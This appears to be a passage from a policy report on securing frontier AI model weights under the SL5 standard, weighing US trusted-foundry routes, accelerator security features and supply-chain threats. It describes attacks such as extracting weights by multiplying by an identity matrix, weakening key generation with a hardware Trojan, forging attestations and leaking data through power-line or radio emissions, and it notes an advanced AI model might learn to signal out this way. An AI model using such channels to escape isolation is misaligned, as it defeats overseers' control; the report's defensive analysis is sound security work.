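Malta's 12 nm process is the most advanced that DMEA has publicly accredited. Nvidia's V100, introduced in 2017 and made on TSMC's 12 nm process, gives a rough idea of what an accelerator made at Malta could do. The V100 has one die of 815 square millimeters, draws 300 watts and can perform about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A B200 in one of Nvidia's rack systems reaches about 2,500 trillion at 1,200 watts. Matching one B200 would take 20 V100s, which would use five times the power.

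This rules Malta out for frontier training. Matching a million B200s with chips like the V100 would take about 520,000 wafers a year at 60 percent yield, well above the plant's entire capacity in 2024. The data centers would draw 12 gigawatts instead of 2.4. Software would also have to divide each training run among 20 times as many chips, which would spend more of their time exchanging data.

Giving the secure site the equivalent of 10,000 B200s would take 200,000 chips, or about 5,200 wafers, which is less than 2 percent of Malta's capacity. The site would draw 120 megawatts instead of 24. That is wasteful but not impossible for a government that puts security first.

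Using the V100 for comparison probably also overstates the gap. Some of the progress since 2017 came from better architecture, which a new 12 nm design could copy. Inference also depends on memory speed, because an accelerator generating text often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than calculating with them. A V100 reads memory at about 0.9 terabytes a second and a B200 at about 8, so nine V100s would match one B200 on that measure. A 12 nm chip with newer memory could narrow the gap further.

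Groq, a US chip designer, went further and left HBM out of its first inference chip altogether. GlobalFoundries made the chip on a 14 nm process, a close relative of the 12 nm one. The chip keeps the weights in about 230 megabytes of on-die memory, so one copy of a one-terabyte model would need more than 4,300 chips. Each die is about 725 square millimeters, and roughly 72 fit on a wafer, so at 60 percent yield those chips would take only about 100 wafers.

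Such a machine would avoid both the HBM shortage and the most demanding kind of packaging. But each copy of the model would need many racks, and the links between chips would become a large part of the cost. Groq's chip was also a commercial product that did not go through DoD's trusted flow. Still, this design has the fewest missing parts of any way to run a large model on chips from an accredited US plant.

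### Three different goals

None of the programs can supply enough accelerators for frontier training today. TSMC's Arizona plant comes closest. It already makes accelerator dies in the United States, but it needs US packaging and a source of memory, and it operates without DoD's usual controls. The National Academies wrote in 2024 that, as long as foreign companies lead, DoD can have trusted chips or the most advanced ones, but "cannot have both in the same chip". Intel's 18A process has since made that less certain for defense processors, but it still holds for accelerators because Intel has no confirmed accelerator on 18A.

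The Academies also warned against relying on one favored domestic company and wanted several competing foundries in the United States or allied countries. For accelerators, a second foundry would help only if the buyer also had a design ready for it and enough packaging and memory.

There is enough manufacturing capacity to supply a secure inference site of 10,000 accelerators. The cheapest approach would be to take 21 carriers of wafers from an existing accelerator's production run and apply special handling rules from the mask shop to the server. This avoids a new design, keeps the existing software and uses memory that the chip's maker has already tested. It depends on the foundry and the packaging company agreeing to those rules for a very small order, which commercial firms have often refused to do for DoD. The US government, if it wanted such a site, or a large AI developer that already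 buys chips by the hundred thousand, would have more to offer them than a typical weapons program does.

Small security chips fit the existing programs best. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses secure components in AI chips or related hardware that could verify a chip's location, limit its use or check that nobody has compromised it. Google already uses hardware of this kind to check the chips in its data centers.

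A security chip can be tiny and doesn't need the newest process. If it measures 25 square millimeters, about 2,700 fit on a wafer. At 90 percent yield, it would take about 4,100 wafers, just over 1 percent of Malta's 2024 capacity, to make 10 million chips, one for every accelerator the industry shipped in a year like 2025. At $10,000 a wafer, a high estimate, they would cost about $41 million, well within the yearly average of DoD's existing contract. Persuading accelerator and server makers to redesign their products around the chip would be harder. CNAS also cautions that commercial versions generally don't withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

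The table lists each route and the newest process it has used. It includes TSMC's Arizona plant for comparison, although DoD did not create it.

| Route | Newest node | Demonstrated volume | Missing link for accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Foundry, Malta | 12 nm | Commercial and defense production; trusted share not public | Competitive speed and efficiency, HBM packaging |
| Split manufacturing | 28 nm | Test chips | A production process and a second factory near the leading edge |
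| RAMP | 12 nm | Three designs | A leading-edge process and tests of packaging |
| RAMP-C and Secure Enclave, Intel | 18A | Defense prototypes; Intel's own PC processors in volume | A confirmed accelerator, proven yield on large dies, HBM |
| SHIP, Intel's half | 10 nm | Prototypes and catalog packages; numbers not public | Packages with HBM in large numbers |
| DARPA's Texas center | None; it stacks finished dies | First bonded dies | A finished process and a high-volume factory |
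| TSMC Arizona | 4 nm | Commercial production, including Blackwell wafers | US packaging, HBM and security rules for sensitive orders |

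## Would the chips be secure enough to hold frontier model weights?

Existing factories could supply a secure site with 10,000 accelerators, but the site's owner would still need confidence that the chips won't leak the weights. The most demanding published standard is SL5, which RAND defined in 2024 after interviewing more than 30 experts. RAND considered only theft of the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out detailed draft controls for SL5 that also cover sabotage. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI developers and wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029.

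The draft assumes a state operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public. They can work for years, spend up to $1 billion, and use access that their government has built up over decades. The operation could design a look-alike for a chip in the victim's servers. It could also offer ten factory workers $10 million each for a tenth of its budget.

### What SL5 asks of an accelerator

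Thiergart and colleagues put every machine that handles the weights into a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside one building. The accelerators there need five features:

- a root of trust that stores keys, holds an identity written into the chip at the factory, and can prove what the chip is running;
- memory isolation that the accelerator itself controls, so that the server's main processor can't read its memory;
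- encryption on the links between accelerators;
- tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and the memory;
- a check that all code, from the firmware to individual operations, carries a valid cryptographic signature.

These features let the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, a kind of protection called confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how it can control who receives a model. As the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. It signs the fingerprints with a key that never leaves the hardware, producing a document called an attestation. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. If they match, the server releases the key to the weights in a form that only the protected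 part of the chip can use. The chip still has to decrypt the weights, because methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models.

Current accelerators offer only part of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell, according to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. The developer therefore has to trust both chips, and an attacker who defeats the main processor's protection may also get past the accelerator's. Commercial designs also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, while SL5 includes them.

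Signed code has a weakness of its own, because an attacker may be able to misuse permitted operations by combining them. An accelerator constantly multiplies a table of weights, *W*, by a table of inputs, *X*. Suppose an attacker controls the main processor and can choose *X* and read the raw result. If *X* is the identity table, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

*WX* = *W*

and the accelerator returns the weights. Multiplying and returning a result are both legitimate, so a signature check on each operation would not stop this.

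The draft suggests two remedies. Firmware could allow only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or the developer could merge many operations into one larger program and verify that it never exposes the weights. The draft's appendix says it is still an open question whether these methods will work for training and other real workloads, and whether accelerators with all the required features will be available in time.

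### No requirement for a trusted foundry

Neither document requires a developer to use an accredited or US foundry. RAND comes closer, calling for developers at SL5 to design their own hardware or buy it from suppliers vetted by a highly reliable source, such as those on a short list drawn up by the national security community.

The task force's draft has 14 controls on buying equipment and managing suppliers. Ten consist mainly of applying existing federal guidance. Under the controls, the developer should keep an inventory of suppliers, use more than one where feasible, pass its security requirements on to subcontractors, screen the people who develop critical hardware, and inspect critical parts. The draft mentions the Trusted Foundry program only once, in a remark that it "could be useful for some components" if the government cooperates. Private companies can't use the program unless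 they are working on a government contract.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They therefore want chip companies to use anti-tamper techniques during manufacturing, but don't specify which ones.

The acceptance test in the draft would probably miss such a backdoor. The developer tests a sample of accelerators to confirm that memory isolation works, attestations are valid and the chips reject unsigned firmware. A chip with a dormant Trojan would pass all three tests. The draft also calls for inspecting critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. This is more likely to find the backdoor, although nobody has publicly searched a whole accelerator for tampering.

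The task force more likely omitted trusted fabrication because requiring it would rule out every competitive accelerator on the market than because the draft is early. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, but trusted fabrication also takes years, so it would belong in this version if the task force considered it essential.

### A Trojan that leaks keys

A hardware Trojan can help an attacker steal weights without transmitting them. Suppose someone who prepares the mask data weakens the random number generator in the root of trust, so that the chip's keys have only 40 unpredictable bits instead of 256. A computer that tries a billion keys a second could test all 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possibilities in about 18 minutes. Network monitoring can't reveal the change because the chip sends nothing unusual.

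The thief still needs a copy of the encrypted weights. The draft creates one opportunity by requiring developers to carry large models between sites on encrypted drives. A thief who copies a drive in transit could decrypt it later if one of the weak keys protects it. The developer can guard against this by encrypting the drive a second time with equipment from another supplier. The draft already requires encryption devices from two suppliers on network links between sites.

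None of DoD's programs would reliably catch the change. A trusted foundry limits who can access the mask data but doesn't check the finished generator. Factory records would look normal, and ordinary images of a stripped chip wouldn't show a change that affected only the doping.

### A component swapped in packaging or transit

An attacker with $1 billion could design a replacement for the logic die at the bottom of a memory stack, or intercept a shipment of servers and replace a chip on each board. The accelerator's built-in identity would expose an imitation of the accelerator, unless someone had copied the secret key. It would not expose replacements for the parts around the accelerator unless those parts had identities too.

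Accredited packaging firms and custody records make it harder to swap a die, and packaging in the United States would remove some international shipments. RAND also suggests that data center staff inspect every device frequently, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, hidden equipment and replaced cables. Staff would be unlikely to notice a changed die inside a sealed package.

### A flaw in a genuine chip

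Even the best-guarded factory will reproduce a design error. If a mistake in the memory isolation lets the main processor read the weights, every accelerator will have that mistake, and inspectors who compare the chip with its layout will miss it because the two match. Firmware signatures don't help if the manufacturer signs a version with a serious bug. An attacker who steals the manufacturer's signing key can also sign malicious firmware, which the accelerators will accept as genuine.

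For the most important hardware, RAND requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design satisfies a stated rule for every possible input, such as that the main processor can never read a certain region of memory. This is much easier to do for a small root of trust than for a whole accelerator. The proof also covers only the rules that engineers specify. A design could satisfy the memory rule and still reveal something about the weights through the time it takes to answer, so RAND also wants the running time not to depend on the weights.

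An accelerator for SL5 would need both a proof about its design and trusted fabrication. The proof doesn't verify what the foundry made, and trusted fabrication can deliver the right circuit without showing that the circuit is secure.

The table summarizes how each route deals with the three attacks. It includes TSMC's Arizona plant for comparison.

| Route | Trojan in the accelerator | Swapped component | Flaw in the genuine chip |
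|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Foundry | Makes it harder to insert; no check of the finished chip | Makes it harder; records can reveal missing parts | Leaves open |
| Split manufacturing | Hinders a targeted Trojan until the adversary can buy the chip | Leaves open, and adds a shipment between factories | Leaves open |
| Inspection of finished chips | Detects some visible changes, in the samples destroyed | Detects extra dies; may miss a look-alike | Leaves open if inspectors only compare the chip with its design |
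| Factory and design data (RAMP) | May detect an altered wafer lot; misses a foundry that falsifies its records | Not tested | Detects some flaws through design review |
| Intel's Secure Enclave | Makes cooperation by managers unlikely; insiders remain a risk | Reduces shipments abroad; memory still comes from outside | Leaves open |
| SHIP and DARPA's Texas center | Leaves open | Reduces shipments abroad; no published tests | Leaves open |
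| TSMC Arizona | Commercial controls only | Leaves open while packaging remains in Taiwan | Leaves open |

No route reliably prevents any of the three attacks at the level of effort SL5 assumes. Combining the routes would help with Trojans and swapped parts, because a cleared workforce, factory records and destructive inspection have different weaknesses. It would help much less with design flaws. RAMP's reviewers found some design flaws, but in chips much simpler than an accelerator.

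### Can isolation replace trusted chips?

A developer could accept that some accelerators may be compromised and rely on an isolated network with a strict limit on outgoing data. A Trojan could then read the whole model but could not send it out quickly.

The time needed to steal a model this way is

*T* = *S* / (*cB*)

where *S* is the size of the weights, *B* is the limit on outgoing data, and *c* is how many times smaller a thief can make the weights and still have something useful. RAND allows at most 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated SL5 network. A one-terabyte model would take 20 months to leak at that rate. But RAND also advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than it appears, which shortens the theft to two months.

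That limit is surprisingly loose for a model of this size. RAND's suggested limit for the next level down, SL4, is 5 percent of the weights a year, or 50 gigabytes for the same model. To compensate, SL5 requires several people to approve anything that leaves, so a thief would also have to hide the weights in files that look legitimate.

The task force tells developers to choose a limit on outgoing data that suits the model's size. If a developer wanted the theft of the weights to take ten years, even after tenfold compression, it could let out only about 320 bytes a second, or roughly 50 words of plain text. A site with 10,000 accelerators, each producing 1,000 words a second, would generate 200,000 times as much.

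Such a strict limit would suit the draft's main case, an AI developer close to automating its own research, because the developer's models would do most of their work inside the isolated network. To save capacity, the developer can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combine results, or send out only a plan for an experiment. A public chatbot can't work this way, so for such services RAND proposes a sealed, tamperproof device that holds the weights and allows only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND knew of no existing version, and the device's hardware would have to be trustworthy because it would keep the weights from getting out.

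Some experts RAND interviewed considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views can be right for different customers, since the disruption depends on how much output has to leave the site.

If the accelerators are isolated and can't communicate freely, the device at the boundary needs the most trust. RAND wants that device to be simple and unable to run arbitrary code, and suggests an FPGA or a custom chip. A site might need only a few dozen of them, and engineers could formally verify such a simple design. Like small security chips, these devices suit DoD's accredited foundries much better than accelerators do.

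### Where isolation fails

A limit on outgoing data protects large secrets better than small ones, such as a 256-bit key, which fits in 32 bytes. Knowledge of how to train better models is also compact, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, warn that it can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as a conversation or a visible screen. They report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who obtained a year's worth of these improvements could therefore reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power. A Trojan in an accelerator would have access to only part of this knowledge, such as the structure of the model and the order of the calculations, but it could send that out long before it finished copying the weights.

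Sabotage doesn't require any outgoing data. A foundry could add a counter that disables the chip after a certain number of clock cycles. At 2 GHz, a 53-bit counter takes about 52 days to reach its limit, so the chip would pass most acceptance tests but could fail during a long training run. If every accelerator contained the same counter and the developer had started them together, they would all fail at about the same time. RAND's definition concerns only theft, so it doesn't cover this kind of failure, but the task force includes integrity and availability among its goals.

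A Trojan could also corrupt training without stopping it. Data has to enter even an isolated site, so an attacker could publish text or images that produce a rare pattern of numbers and activate the Trojan. The draft requires developers to screen outside data for material meant to manipulate a model, but it acknowledges that the best available methods don't work against sophisticated attackers. The screening also may not check for a pattern that affects only the circuit.

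Planting a specific hidden behavior in a model by altering a chip would be very difficult, because the attacker would have to predict, perhaps years ahead, how the developer would arrange the calculations. Training also tolerates many small errors. Crude sabotage that makes the model worse and wastes months of work is more plausible.

The developer can check for a Trojan that corrupts calculations by repeating a random sample of them on another company's chips. If the Trojan corrupts one calculation in a million, repeating about 3 million gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error, and takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in a training run. Rounding could hide very small changes, as it can with Freivalds's test.

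Isolation can also fail through physical emissions. Deliberately varying a chip's power use can turn its wiring into a weak radio transmitter. RAND cites a 2020 demonstration that used ordinary memory modules as Wi-Fi transmitters. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might learn to signal this way. They require shielded racks that weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. Their draft relies on equipment that smooths the building's power supply to hide slower changes in power use, which fall below that range.

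At one bit a second, an attacker using such a channel would need more than 250,000 years to copy a one-terabyte model, but just over four minutes to copy a 256-bit key. Against channels this slow, the shielding therefore mainly protects keys and other small secrets.

### When the root of trust is compromised

Attestation may not reveal a compromised accelerator, because the attestation comes from the chip under suspicion. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that the hardware's private key must not have leaked and that the hardware must measure and sign the software correctly. Otherwise, an attacker can forge the attestation document.

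A thief with a leaked key could write a program that imitates an accelerator, signs the approved fingerprints and requests the weights from the key server. Isolation is a good defense against this because an outsider can't reach the server. If a Trojan alters the measurement instead, a genuine accelerator inside the site could run malicious firmware and report that it is running the approved version. The developer would then send it the weights, and only the limit on outgoing data would be left to prevent theft.

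This also weakens the claim that SL5 has many layers of protection. RAND calls for eight independent layers, each of which should stay secure even if all the others fail. The root of trust, memory isolation, link encryption and code checks are all part of the same accelerator. One change at the foundry could defeat all of them, so they count as a single layer against a compromised foundry. A separate security chip from an accredited plant would add an independent layer, but only for keys and firmware.

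### Proposals for the supply chain

Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 RAND report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that AI companies will not fix these problems by themselves because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromise. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo therefore wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years, so that the country can use them if it needs to.

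The program would start with the Commerce Department mapping the supply chain from the factory to the data center, including shipping routes and the places where someone could tamper with components. The department would identify parts that have only one source or come from adversary countries, and estimate the cost and performance of alternatives. This would be fairly cheap and would show where inspectors should concentrate. However, the map wouldn't verify any chips, and it would be very useful to spies.

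Nevo also suggests lists of trusted suppliers that meet strict security standards. DoD's nearly 20 years of experience with such lists has shown that accreditation is of little use when the accredited companies don't make the needed technology. If a strict standard excluded two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, AI developers could not get enough of it, and a standard lenient enough to admit all three might change very little.

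The government might then pay for domestic production of the most critical parts. The cost would depend on which parts count as critical. Small security chips and boundary devices would cost little, but producing memory and advanced packaging at the scale frontier developers need would require new factories.

Another idea is a strategic reserve of AI components, modeled on the US petroleum reserve. It would give inspectors time to examine chips before anyone needed them. Unlike oil, accelerators lose value quickly. At the recent rate of improvement, new chips would be about four times as fast as the stored ones after three years. The stored chips could still run trained models but would be a poor choice for frontier training.

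The largest item is a set of government-owned SL5 data centers, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure is plausible because the accelerators for a site as large as Colossus 2 would cost about $14.5 billion at Epoch's average price. Before building the data centers, the government would test the methods at small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. In an emergency, the pilot sites could also house models found to need protection only after they were trained.

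Time may be a harder constraint than money. Security features have to be in the design before tape-out, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware features take years to develop, so a developer that wants them in its accelerators by 2029 has to persuade chip companies soon. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list supply-chain verification among the measures that organizations should plan years ahead, and say the highest levels of protection may require government help. A pilot site could start sooner with commercial accelerators on an isolated network and boundary devices from an accredited foundry, then replace the accelerators when better-protected ones become available.
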